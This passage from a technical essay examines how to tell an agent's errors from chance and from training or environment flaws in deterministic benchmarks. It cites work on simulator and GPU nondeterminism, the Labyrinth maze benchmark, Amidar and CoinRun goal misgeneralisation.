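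A step cost of 0.01 makes the detour show up in the return. Each wrong move lowers the return by 0.02, half for the move itself and half for the move back. An agent that turned round after move 4 would score 0.88 when the maximum is 0.92, and moves 3 and 4 would account for the missing 0.04. Gavenski and Rodrigues include a step cost in Labyrinth and adjust the reward at the goal so that the shortest route always earns 1.

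### Which step lost the episode

In the example, move 3 was the first mistake and move 5 was the point of no return. Either might reasonably count as the decisive error.

Chess has a well-established version of the point of no return. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result under perfect play. They call a move a blunder if it worsens that result for the player who makes it, for example by turning a forced win into a draw. They leave out positions that are already lost, because no move can make the result worse. Likewise, in the version of the maze without a step cost, nothing the agent does after move 5 can count against it. The definition of a blunder ignores how difficult a position is to play, so a move that keeps a theoretical draw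 is not a blunder even if most players would go on to lose.

*ReCast* (2026), which studies failures of language-model agents, instead defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest decisive error. To test a step, an evaluator replaces its action with a correct one and lets the system continue. If the new run succeeds, that step is a decisive error. If the maze agent knows the rest of the route, the root cause under this rule is move 3. That is probably the more useful answer for someone who wants to improve the agent, and a penalty for each step would also reveal it.

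Rerunning works well when the rerun is deterministic. If it is random, a new run may succeed only by luck. After the slip in the slippery maze, a perfect agent restarted from move 1 would succeed 66% of the time, although there was nothing wrong with move 1. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents, whose own choices are random. Rerunning from an early, harmless step also resamples the later step that mattered, so the early step appears to be at fault. Shah reruns many times from each step and picks the latest one from which rerunning still measurably changes the outcome. In the slippery maze, however, that rule would pick move 3, where the agent chose correctly but slipped. The rule identifies the step at which the episode failed, but not whether the agent or the environment caused the failure. Shah's demonstrations avoid this difficulty by using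 simulated tools that give reproducible results.

Suppose an agent fails only if it gets both of two steps wrong. Measured against the best policy, the first mistake accounts for none of the lost return, because the agent could still have succeeded, and the second accounts for all of it. Shah also offers a method based on the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. In a simulated failure of this kind, it gave the two steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Neither answer is wrong, because they rest on different conventions about shared blame, and making the environment deterministic does not determine which convention to use.

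A small experiment illustrates how good actions can still end in failure when transitions are random. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, estimate the advantage of a language model's actions from how much reinforcement learning raised or lowered their probability. They trained a model on two puzzle games, generated 128 attempts at each of 64 starting configurations, and used the estimated advantages to pick one attempt per configuration. In Sokoban, a deterministic game about pushing boxes, the best version of the method picked a successful attempt every time. In a version of *Frozen Lake* where the intended move works 80% of the time, it beat random picking but fell far short of always picking a successful attempt. Oh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to transition noise. The decomposition predicts such a shortfall, because the attempt with the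 best actions may still have ended in a hole. However, the two games differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the split depends on

The division between skill and luck changes with the reference policy. An agent that always walks into the same pit on its third move makes no errors when measured against its own policy, because it does as badly as it normally does. The starting value, the return and every advantage are 0.

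The choice of reference policy can also shift the whole blame between chance and the agent. For example, the agent in the modified maze that cannot find its way back after a slip might slip on move 3 of an 8-move level. Measured against the agent's own policy, the slip ruined the episode, and the luck terms are again +0.035, +0.037 and −0.735. A better agent would have walked back, so the slip did no harm when measured against the best policy, and the agent lost practically the whole point by wandering afterwards. The best policy is the natural reference for judging whether the agent is at fault, but the equation works equally well with either.

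The split also requires state values, which are known in the toy maze but not in most environments. Suppose an evaluator uses the values from the deterministic maze, where every tile on the route is worth 1, for the slippery one. For the agent that slipped on move 3, the luck terms become +0.05, +0.05 and −0.95. Each of its three correct moves now has a skill term of −0.05, so the evaluator attributes 0.15 of the loss to an agent that made no mistakes. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the luck terms still average to zero, however inaccurate the values are, as long as the probabilities of the chance events are right. The error therefore averages out over many episodes, though it can still distort the split for a single one.

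Inaccurate value estimates cause fewer problems in a deterministic environment. They can misstate the ceiling or place an error at the wrong step, but they cannot lead the evaluator to attribute any of the return to chance, because the luck term is zero whatever values the evaluator uses.

Estimating values can also make training much slower. Pan and Schölkopf had to train a separate model of each game's transitions to estimate the luck term, which raised the training time from about 2 hours to about 15. Estimated values are also open to abuse. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) examined methods related to *AIVAT* (2016), which subtracts estimated luck from game results. They fitted the value function to the same 10,000 poker hands they were evaluating. One fitted function made every player a big winner, which is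 impossible in a game where one player's gains are the others' losses. With other functions, they could make the poker program Pluribus a clear winner or a clear loser on the same hands. They advise evaluators to finalise the value function before looking at the results.

The luck term is zero in a deterministic environment only if the agent can see the full state. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extends the equation to agents that see only part of it. The paper replaces the state with the history of what the agent has observed, so the luck term also covers whatever the agent could not have known. Suppose an agent in a maze reaches a fork with no clue to the right way, chooses left and finds a dead end. Given its history, each way was equally likely to be right, so the equation counts the result as bad luck,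 although nothing in the maze is random.

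## What else must hold before a failure can be charged to the agent

In a deterministic maze, an agent that falls short of the best possible return took at least one action when a better one was available. An evaluator usually wants to conclude more, for example that the agent could have known which action was better, that it would fail again, or that its training method is flawed. Six further conditions must hold for such conclusions. Four concern the test itself, and the other two help the evaluator decide whether a flaw in one agent is also a flaw in the method or the training levels.

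### The level is solvable in time

Suppose the agent has 12 moves, and a maze generator produces a level whose shortest route takes 14. Even a perfect agent fails this level. Its ceiling (the best possible score) is 0, but an evaluator who assumes a ceiling of 1 will count the episode as an error. If one test level in ten is like this and every training level is solvable, a perfect agent shows a generalisation gap of 10 points, although nothing in either set is random.

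A time limit can also distort the gap between training and test scores when every level is solvable. Each wrong move uses up two moves, one to make it and one to undo it. With a limit of 12 moves, an agent can make four wrong moves and still finish a 4-move level, but only two on an 8-move level. If training levels take 4 moves and test levels take 8, an agent that makes three wrong moves in every maze would score 100% in training and 0% on the test. The agent is responsible for its wrong moves, but it makes as many in training as on the test, so the gap comes from the limit. Setting the limit at three times each level's shortest route would remove this gap.

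When transitions are deterministic, one recorded sequence of actions that reaches the goal in time is enough to prove that a task is solvable, because replaying it always gives the same result. Nagarajan and colleagues faced a similar problem with their 100 start states for Breakout. They reached each one by playing a fixed sequence of dozens of actions, and they made sure that none was so poor that it would stop an agent from playing well.

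### The agent can observe what it needs

Even in a deterministic maze, an agent can fail through bad luck if it reaches a fork with no clue about which way to go. If the goal is on each side equally often and the wrong way leads to a pit, no policy can average more than 50% success. An evaluator who can see the layouts may still think the agent is careless, because someone who knows where the goal is can reach it every time.

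Whether information is hidden also depends on the agent's memory. If the wrong way leads to a short dead end instead of a pit, the agent can walk in, see the wall and come back. An agent with memory then takes the other way, but one without memory sees the same fork and makes the same choice again. Both agents had the information they needed, so here it is reasonable to blame the second agent's design.

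To check whether the agent had enough information to choose the right action, an evaluator can look for situations in which the agent has observed exactly the same things but the right actions differ. If there are too many levels to compare, the evaluator can train a second agent the same way but show it the hidden information. If the second agent stops failing, the missing information probably caused the failures.

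### The agent does not sample its actions, or runs repeatedly

Suppose a maze agent chooses the right move 98% of the time on every tile and otherwise walks into a pit, so it completes an 8-move level about 85% of the time. Every failure contains a mistake, with a negative skill term, so the agent is to blame for it. But an evaluator who sees one failure might conclude that the agent doesn't know this maze, even though it would probably succeed on the next attempt.

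A single success can mislead in the same way. On the expense task in *SaaS-Bench* where Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, a second model, Opus, also scored 0.80 in its best run. Someone who saw only the two 0.80 runs would have rated the models equal. Scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, which the paper attributes to the larger number of decisions where two runs can diverge.

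An evaluator can switch sampling off, as Nagarajan and colleagues did, but this changes the policy and may make it worse. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes an agent that sees a whole maze from above and walks into a wall. Because it stays on the same tile and sees the same picture, it walks into the wall again and never solves the maze. An agent that sampled its moves would eventually try a different move. It is therefore safer to test a policy in the form people will use, and to repeat the runs if that form involves sampling.

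### The simulator is deterministic in fact

A simulator can have deterministic rules and still give different results each time it runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. Suiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

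In the first calculation, rounding removes the 0.1. Rounding errors like this can vary between runs on graphics processors (GPUs). They can affect simulated physics, but not the toy maze, where positions are whole numbers.

MuJoCo is a physics engine widely used in robotics research. According to its documentation, reloading a saved state and repeating a step gives an identical next state only if the software version and processor type are unchanged. The user must also have saved the whole state, including some internal values that help the engine start its next calculation. The same recorded actions will probably lead to a different trajectory in another version. Contact between objects magnifies any numerical difference, and the documentation describes this as a property of all rigid-body simulators and of the real world.

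Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, documentation for a robot-learning platform, offers a similar guarantee for rigid bodies and jointed mechanisms, but not for cloth or soft bodies. It also warns against changing objects' physical materials during a simulation, because this can change the order of the GPU's calculations.

The results of independent tests are more complicated. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, ran seven GPU simulators with fixed seeds and all deliberate randomness switched off. In each simulator, a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes. They ran 16 copies of the scene in parallel, repeated the whole run ten times, and compared where the cubes were after five seconds.

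| Simulator | Do parallel copies differ within a run? | Do repeated runs differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis, MJX | No | No |
| Isaac Lab, ManiSkill | Yes | No |
| MuJoCo Playground | No | Yes |
| Madrona, MuJoCo Warp | Yes | Yes |

Isaac Lab gave the same results in every run, as users would expect from its documentation. But within a run, the cubes' positions differed between parallel copies of the scene by 4.2 cm on average, about twice the width of a cube. If an evaluator tests two agents in different copies, a difference in physics can look like a difference in skill, and repeating the whole evaluation will not reveal the problem. The experiment covered one scene on one GPU, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

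Soft bodies can diverge much further. In *PhysLDM*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026) ran one soft-body scene five times from identical inputs, and matching points on the objects ended up as much as 44 cm apart. They also ran 300 scenes twice each, and the two results differed by more than 1% of the object's size in 23.7% of the scenes and by more than 5% in 7.7%. Most scenes were therefore nearly repeatable, but runs can still end differently when an outcome is finely balanced. In one scene, a soft key dropped on the ground fell in a different direction each time. If the task had been to make it fall to the left, the same actions would have succeeded in one run and failed in the other.

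**GPU arithmetic.** The agent's own neural network also runs on this hardware. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, does not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, even with the same seed, according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026). One optional feature times several algorithms and keeps the fastest, so small timing fluctuations can change the choice even on the same machine. Users can switch this feature off and require deterministic operations, which are often slower. Some of the variation affects only training. In several common implementations of attention, a component of most language models, running a trained network is deterministic but the calculations that update it are not.

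Fixing the random seed does not always make a run repeatable. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), a study of ecosystems simulated on GPUs, repeating an experiment with the same seed did not reliably reproduce its results.

A hosted language model can give different answers to identical requests. According to research by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025), the main reason is that the server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size varies with the server's load and affects the order of the arithmetic. In a test that Suiche reports, 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different outputs. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens.

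Setting the sampling temperature to 0 does not eliminate variation between runs. In one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the spread between runs was larger at temperature 0 (1.2%) than at 0.6 (0.7%). A more effective remedy is to write low-level routines whose results do not depend on the batch size. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), such routines make repeated outputs identical to the last bit.

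Higher numerical precision also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. In a common 16-bit number format, accuracy varied modestly on easier problems and much more on harder ones. A 32-bit format reduced the divergence substantially. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that requires less computation and narrows the differences between number formats but does not guarantee identical outputs. An evaluator who rents a model from a company usually controls none of these settings, and should treat the agent as one that samples its actions.

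The best way to check that a simulator is deterministic is to replay one recorded sequence of actions, without the agent, several times in every parallel copy and compare the final states exactly. The replay should be as long as a real episode, because small differences take time to grow. In the training experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, GPU rounding made the agents choose different actions only after tens of thousands of steps.

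### Several trained agents show the same failure

Suppose a training method produces a good maze agent four times out of five. An evaluator who trains only one agent has a 20% chance of getting a bad one, and may then reject a method that usually works. The failures are that agent's fault, but they are weak evidence against the method. Nagarajan and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues (2018), who trained two groups of agents with the same code and found a statistically significant difference between them that came only from the random seeds.

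Fixing the seed does not help, because it only recreates the same lucky or unlucky agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and recommends training with several. Even five may be too few, because if a method produces a flawed agent 45% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that all five agents will be sound. Testing the five on more levels measures each one more accurately, but the evaluator still has only five samples of what the method produces.

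The point at which training stops also matters. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their agents every 250,000 steps. Even when they had removed all chance from training, an agent's score from a single start state often changed sharply between consecutive tests. A failure on one level may therefore disappear after a little more training and later come back.

If all five agents fail on the same levels, bad luck in training is an unlikely explanation. The cause could still be the method or the levels all five trained on.

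### The training levels determine the right behaviour

Suppose the goal lies to the right of the start in every training maze. An agent can then get full marks with the rule "go to the goal" or with the rule "keep heading right". An agent that learned the second rule fails in a test maze with the goal on the left. The test maze is deterministic, solvable and fully visible, but nothing in training favoured one rule over the other.

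Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in the research paper behind Ghosh's article of the same title, turn this problem into a general argument. A limited set of training levels is compatible with many possible environments, which agree on those levels and differ elsewhere. On a new level, the agent is in one of these environments but cannot tell which. The true state therefore includes both the visible state and the identity of the environment, and the agent observes only the visible state. This turns a fully observed problem into a partly observed one, which Ghosh and colleagues call an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions with hidden state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge.

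Write $D$ for what the agent experienced in training, $M$ for a possible environment and $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. The expected return on the test is then

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

This is an average over the environments that fit the training experience, weighted by their probability. It holds if the probabilities assigned before training were right. A policy that is perfect in one of these environments can do very badly on average.

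Their main example is a game in which the agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label. A right guess scores 0 and ends the episode, while a wrong guess scores -1 and the agent has to guess again. They trained an agent with deep Q-learning, the method that Nagarajan and colleagues used for Breakout. On a new picture, the agent either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two modified versions scored better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from the most to the least likely. All three had performed equally well in training, so nobody could have predicted from their training scores which would do best on new pictures.

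Suppose training leaves an 80% chance that a picture shows a T-shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat, and that an episode ends after ten guesses. An agent that always guesses "T-shirt" loses 2 points on average, while one that guesses "T-shirt" first and then "coat" loses only 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, and Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here that means guessing "T-shirt" two times in three, for an average loss of about 0.8.

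The best behaviour on a new level can even be one that was inferior on every training level. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. It learns to read every training map perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to keep looking, even though training rewarded it for using the map.

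### Whether to blame the agent, the method or the training set

When the agent in the guessing game calls a coat a T-shirt ten times in a row, there is a good case for blaming it. The picture contains enough information to name the garment, and repeating a guess that was just shown to be wrong is a mistake whatever the garment is.

One could also blame the study. The training pictures did not establish what this picture showed, and "T-shirt" was the best first guess. An agent that learns in training to be right the first time also has little reason to learn what to do after a mistake.

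Each answer is right about a different part of the score. The agent lost 10 points. An agent that made the best use of the same training would have lost 1, by guessing "T-shirt" once before trying "coat". The training set therefore accounts for 1 point and the agent's behaviour for the other 9. Whether those 9 also count against the method depends on whether another method could have produced a better agent from the same pictures.

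Ghosh and colleagues provide evidence that methods can differ in this way. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with their combined policy. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. Averaged over five training runs, LEEP scored higher on the test in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided the decline. Both algorithms had the same number of training levels, so the difference is due to the method. PPO's poor result with few levels suggests that the size of the training set mattered too.

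The split between 1 point and 9 depends on the 80% and 20% probabilities, and nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for real pictures or games. An evaluator can still look for the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time. If the failure disappears when another agent is trained with the same method on the same levels, the first agent was probably flawed. If it persists across training runs but disappears with another method on the same levels, the original method is at fault. If it disappears only when the training levels are more varied, the original training set was probably too narrow.

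| Condition | What goes wrong without it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The level is solvable in time | Even a perfect agent fails | Find one sequence of actions that reaches the goal in time |
| The agent can observe what it needs | Hidden facts act like bad luck | Look for identical observations that call for different actions |
| The agent does not sample its actions, or runs repeatedly | One unlucky choice looks like a lasting gap in knowledge | Run the agent several times on the same level |
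| The simulator is deterministic in fact | The same actions lead to different outcomes | Replay recorded actions in every parallel copy and compare the final states |
| Several trained agents show the same failure | One bad training run discredits a sound method | Train more agents with different seeds |
| The training levels determine the right behaviour | The agent gets the blame for what its training could not teach | Retrain on more varied levels |

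## Controlled tests in deterministic environments and what they found

Gavenski and Rodrigues presented the maze benchmark Labyrinth at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It is designed to meet several of these conditions. Every maze has a solution, the agent normally sees the whole maze, and no transition is random. None of the six imitation-learning methods they tested solved more than 5% of the 5×5 mazes in the test set. Random transitions caused none of these failures, and a few further runs show what caused many of them. Earlier researchers had used a similar method with the video games Amidar and CoinRun, changing one feature of a level and watching what the agent did.

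### How Labyrinth works

A Labyrinth maze is a grid of tiles, which the program stores as a graph. Each tile is a node, and an edge joins two neighbouring tiles if no wall separates them. The agent moves one tile at a time. A move into a wall leaves it where it is but still uses a step. By default the agent sees a picture of the whole maze, with its own position, the start and the goal marked.

The graph contains every possible move, so a solver can list all the routes to the goal and find the best action on any tile. This makes it possible to compute the value of every tile under the best policy and the skill term of every move. An evaluator can also put the agent on any tile and check whether it chooses well there. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out that in Atari games and simulated robots, it is virtually impossible to define the best action in most states.

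To keep the training, validation and test sets separate, the generator computes a short fingerprint of each layout and rejects any layout it has already used. (Researchers normally use a validation set to make choices during development and save the test set for the final score.) Two different mazes can still share a route from start to goal, especially if they are small, so a new layout does not guarantee a new solution.

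For a maze of width $w$ and height $h$ whose shortest route has length $L$, the reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{0.1}{wh} & \text{away from the goal} \\[2ex] 1 + L \times \dfrac{0.1}{wh} & \text{at the goal} \end{cases}$$

The bonus at the goal cancels the step penalties of the shortest route, so the maximum score is 1 in every maze and differences in route length cannot create a generalisation gap for a perfect agent. In a 5×5 maze, each step deducts 0.004, so an agent that takes ten unnecessary steps scores 0.96.

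One variant of Labyrinth adds ice tiles that always break and end the episode, whereas the ice in *Frozen Lake* makes the player slide at random. The generator picks a maze with at least two routes and puts ice only on tiles that belong to one of them, so a safe route always remains. If an evaluator then moves the ice to the other route, an agent that has learned to avoid ice will change its path, but one that has memorised the path will fall through.

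In another variant, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door before it can reach the goal. The generator uses only mazes in which all routes to the goal share at least one tile. It puts the door on the last shared tile and the key on a reachable tile that is on none of the routes. If the key were on the way to the goal, an agent that ignored keys could pick it up by accident and appear to understand the task. Deterministic transitions don't prevent this kind of lucky success, so the designers had to prevent it through the layout.

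### What six imitation learners scored

Gavenski and Rodrigues trained all six methods on 100 mazes of 5×5 tiles, each with the start in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right. Behavioural cloning (BC) learns to predict the teacher's action from a picture of the maze. DAgger also trains on the teacher's actions for situations that the learner reaches on its own. BCO and IUPE are given the teacher's states and have to infer its actions. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the teacher's, and rewards the learner when that network mistakes its behaviour for the teacher's. SQIL uses reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstrations.

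The table shows the share of mazes each method solved. In the last two columns, the mazes have familiar wall layouts but a new start position, or new start and goal positions.

| Method | Training | Validation | Test | New start | New start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37% | 6% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 2% | 3% | 73% | 0% |
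| SQIL | 4% | 1% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

The paper's text and tables disagree in places. For 4×4 mazes with a new start and goal, IUPE's success rate is 50% in the text and 18% in the table. The table is probably right, because the average reward it lists for those episodes is consistent with 18%.

The average rewards also indicate how the agents failed. When every episode fails, the average is −4.00, which equals a penalty of 0.004 for each of 1,000 steps. DAgger solved 4% of the test mazes. If those successes earned about 1 and all the failures earned −4, its average would be −3.80, which matches the table. The other test results for 5×5 mazes fit the same pattern, except that IUPE's average of −3.85 is slightly lower than the −3.75 its 5% success rate would give. In nearly all episodes, the agents apparently either reached the goal fairly quickly or wandered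 until time ran out.

This is expected of an agent that has no memory and does not sample its actions. A 5×5 maze has 25 tiles, so after 25 moves the agent must have visited some tile twice, and from then on it repeats the same loop.

Every test maze has a solution that the agent could in principle find from the picture, so each failed episode contains at least one bad action. The scores are much less useful for ranking the methods, because a different draw of 100 test mazes could easily have put behavioural cloning ahead of IUPE. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 11% for IUPE's score of 5%, and about 1% to 7% for behavioural cloning's 2%.

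The paper's error margins do not cover luck in training either, since they measure how much results vary between mazes rather than between training runs. Behavioural cloning's average test reward is −3.90 ± 0.70, and 0.70 is exactly the standard deviation if 2 mazes in 100 score 1 and the rest score −4.

IUPE's results on unseen mazes are harder to explain, because it solved 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes. If the two sets were equally hard, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Gavenski and Rodrigues take the drop as evidence that IUPE did not learn to navigate. But both sets were new to it, so a lack of navigation skill should have hurt it in both. The difference could instead come from easier validation mazes, or from selecting the version of the agent with the best validation score.

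### How much of the failure came from the training

Behavioural cloning solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on. Because it had not yet learned the training mazes well, its 2% score on the test is weak evidence of how well imitation carries over to new mazes.

Gavenski and Rodrigues therefore ran two more experiments with it. In the first, they trained it for 10,000 passes through the demonstrations instead of 1,000, and it solved every training maze and 34% of the test mazes, up from 2%. In the second, they used ResNet-18, a larger network for processing the pictures, and it again solved every training maze and reached 53% on the test. Luck in the choice of mazes cannot account for the first rise. The second is probably real too, although each figure seems to come from a single trained agent.

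About half of the original test failures disappeared while the learning method and the training mazes stayed the same. Those failures came from the training setup, not from imitation learning itself. The cause of the remaining 47% is still unknown. An evaluator could look for it by adding training mazes or trying other networks.

The generalisation gap would have been a misleading measure of this progress. It was 35 points after the short training, 66 after the long training and 47 with the larger network. The first agent would have ranked best because it did badly in both training and testing, which kept its gap small.

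Success rates also exaggerate how much the agents' individual decisions improved. The goal is at least eight moves from the start. If an agent must make eight correct moves in a row and has the same chance of getting each one right, a success rate of 2% corresponds to 61% correct moves, 34% to 87%, and 53% to 92%. This is only a rough guide, because real routes are often longer and some mistakes are harmless. In Labyrinth, an evaluator can calculate the exact percentage by comparing the agent's choice with the best one on every tile.

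Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that the agent has not learned how to navigate, even after the improvement. A success rate of 53% does fall short of that skill, since a simple search procedure solves every maze. But an agent that had only memorised routes would be unlikely to solve half of a set of new mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues's analysis of the networks suggests something in between. For several of the methods, the training pictures that the network treated as most similar to a new one often showed the agent in a different place but with similar walls around it. These agents may have learned what to do near certain patterns of walls without learning to plan a whole route.

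### Moving the start and the goal

The last two columns of the table come closest to a controlled experiment. All six methods did slightly better than in training when only the start moved, but they failed in every maze when the goal moved as well.

One explanation is that the agents had learned to go to the upper right corner. The goal was there in every training maze, so training did not favour going to the marked goal over going to that corner. Gavenski and Rodrigues instead point to the actions the routes require. Routes to the upper right consist mostly of moves up and to the right, whereas routes between random places use all four directions about equally, so an agent with a habit of moving up and right would fail on them. Both explanations are consistent with a success rate of 0%, although they predict different paths.

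Good test results can overstate how well an agent generalises. On the smaller 4×4 mazes, behavioural cloning solved 34% of the training mazes and 37% of the test mazes, and IUPE solved 50% and 68%, so neither did worse on the test mazes. With a new start and goal, behavioural cloning fell to 6% and IUPE to 18%. The earlier test was probably easy because small mazes with the same start and goal often share routes.

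SQIL did best in this last condition, with 21%, although it had been the worst of the six on the ordinary test. Gavenski and Rodrigues suspect that its training led it to try more varied actions, which sometimes happened to lead to the goal. If so, some of its successes were due to luck, even though the maze had no random transitions.

### The explicit case for determinism

The Labyrinth paper emphasises control over the mazes and known best actions. A year later, its two researchers and a colleague argued explicitly for determinism in *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026), writing that deterministic transitions ensure "that failures reflect the agent's limitations rather than chance". They want researchers to test whether imitation learners can recombine what they have learned, for example by stacking familiar blocks in a new order, and their formal definition of such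 a test includes deterministic transitions.

The argument is sound for random transitions, but *Beyond Mimicry* draws too much from it. According to the paper, an agent that fails such a test lacks "compositional understanding", the ability to recombine known parts. The Labyrinth results count against this. The agent solved 2% of new mazes after 1,000 passes and 34% after 10,000, so a large part of its early limitation was too little training. *Beyond Mimicry* also contrasts generalisation as a "statistical property" with generalisation as something measurable, but a success rate on 100 mazes is still a statistic, and it is uncertain because it depends on which mazes were chosen.

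Failures can be hard to interpret even in a deterministic environment. Procgen's games have deterministic transitions, as Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Yet Gavenski and colleagues complain that when an agent fails on a new Procgen level, nobody can tell whether it lacked understanding or met an entirely new game mechanic, because many features of a level change at once.

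To deal with this, *Beyond Mimicry* proposes to measure how far each test level is from the training levels. The distance could be the number of parts one has to delete or insert to turn one level into the other. Replacing a blue block with a yellow one takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is 2. If $SR(d)$ is the agent's success rate at distance $d$ and $p$ is the lowest acceptable rate, its *generalisation boundary* is

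$$\delta(p) = \sup\{d : SR(d) \ge p\}$$

An agent's boundary is the greatest distance at which it still meets the required success rate $p$. Two agents with the same average score can have very different boundaries. However, the definition ignores failures at shorter distances. For $p = 0.9$, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time at distance 1, 40% at distance 2 and 92% at distance 3 has a boundary of 3. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is not yet clear how often this happens.

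### One filled line in Amidar

Researchers had been changing single features of deterministic games for some years before Labyrinth. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment. The episode ends when the player touches one of five enemies. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game so they could alter it, and they state that its transitions are deterministic. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, and the player always starts in the same place.

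They took an agent that played this game well and filled in one of the 88 line segments before play began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten.

The agent always takes the action it rates highest and nothing in the game is random, so the two episodes differ only because of the filled segment. One pair is therefore enough to show that the segment caused the drop. In a random game, the researchers would have needed many episodes of each kind.

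A single pair does not show how common the problem is, because that segment might have been unusual. Witty and colleagues also filled as many as four random segments, added a new segment, removed or shifted enemies, and moved the player's starting point. Rewards fell most when they filled segments or moved the player. In those tests, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the agent had covered a single segment.

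To check whether the altered games were harder to play, they also trained a separate agent on each kind of alteration and compared its reward with that of the original agent in the original game. An agent trained with filled segments earned 77% as much, and one trained with random starting points earned 90%. High rewards were therefore possible in these games, so the original agent's collapse was its own failure. The check was less useful for games with fewer enemies, where the specially trained agent earned only 14%. Removing enemies ought to make the game easier, so that agent had probably trained badly, and its score is weak evidence of the best possible result.

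Starting each training episode with 50 random moves nearly doubled the agents' reward in the altered games. Longer training, which helped so much in Labyrinth, raised the reward in the original game but slightly reduced it in the altered ones. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that more training would fix a failure.

### A wrong goal in CoinRun

The Amidar agent seemed to lose its ability to play. An agent can also keep its abilities but use them for the wrong purpose, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call *goal misgeneralisation* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original game, in which the character starts on the far left and the coin is on the far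 right. Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version, which has deterministic transitions.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents trained on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the coin was placed at random in the test, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately, because an agent that dies on the way and an agent that runs past the coin both score zero. They called it a failure of capability when an agent died or got stuck. An agent that reached the end of the level without the coin was still capable but had pursued the wrong goal.

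The agent's goal was still unclear, because "run to the wall" and "run to the right" both fit the training levels. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached this wall in 114 recorded episodes and went straight through every time, past the spot where the coin had always been. If those episodes are representative, the chance that it would stop at the wall is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The count leaves out episodes in which the agent never reached the wall, so it is evidence about the agent's goal, not its skill.

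The agent's network did not have one consistent goal. One part of such an agent chooses actions, and another, the *critic*, estimates how valuable a situation is. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, but the agent ran on through it. The critic's estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible.

Accidents can affect this test too, because an agent may bump into the coin while it runs to the right. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by making the coin invisible. The agent that could see the coin missed it somewhat less often than one that could not, so it did not ignore coins completely.

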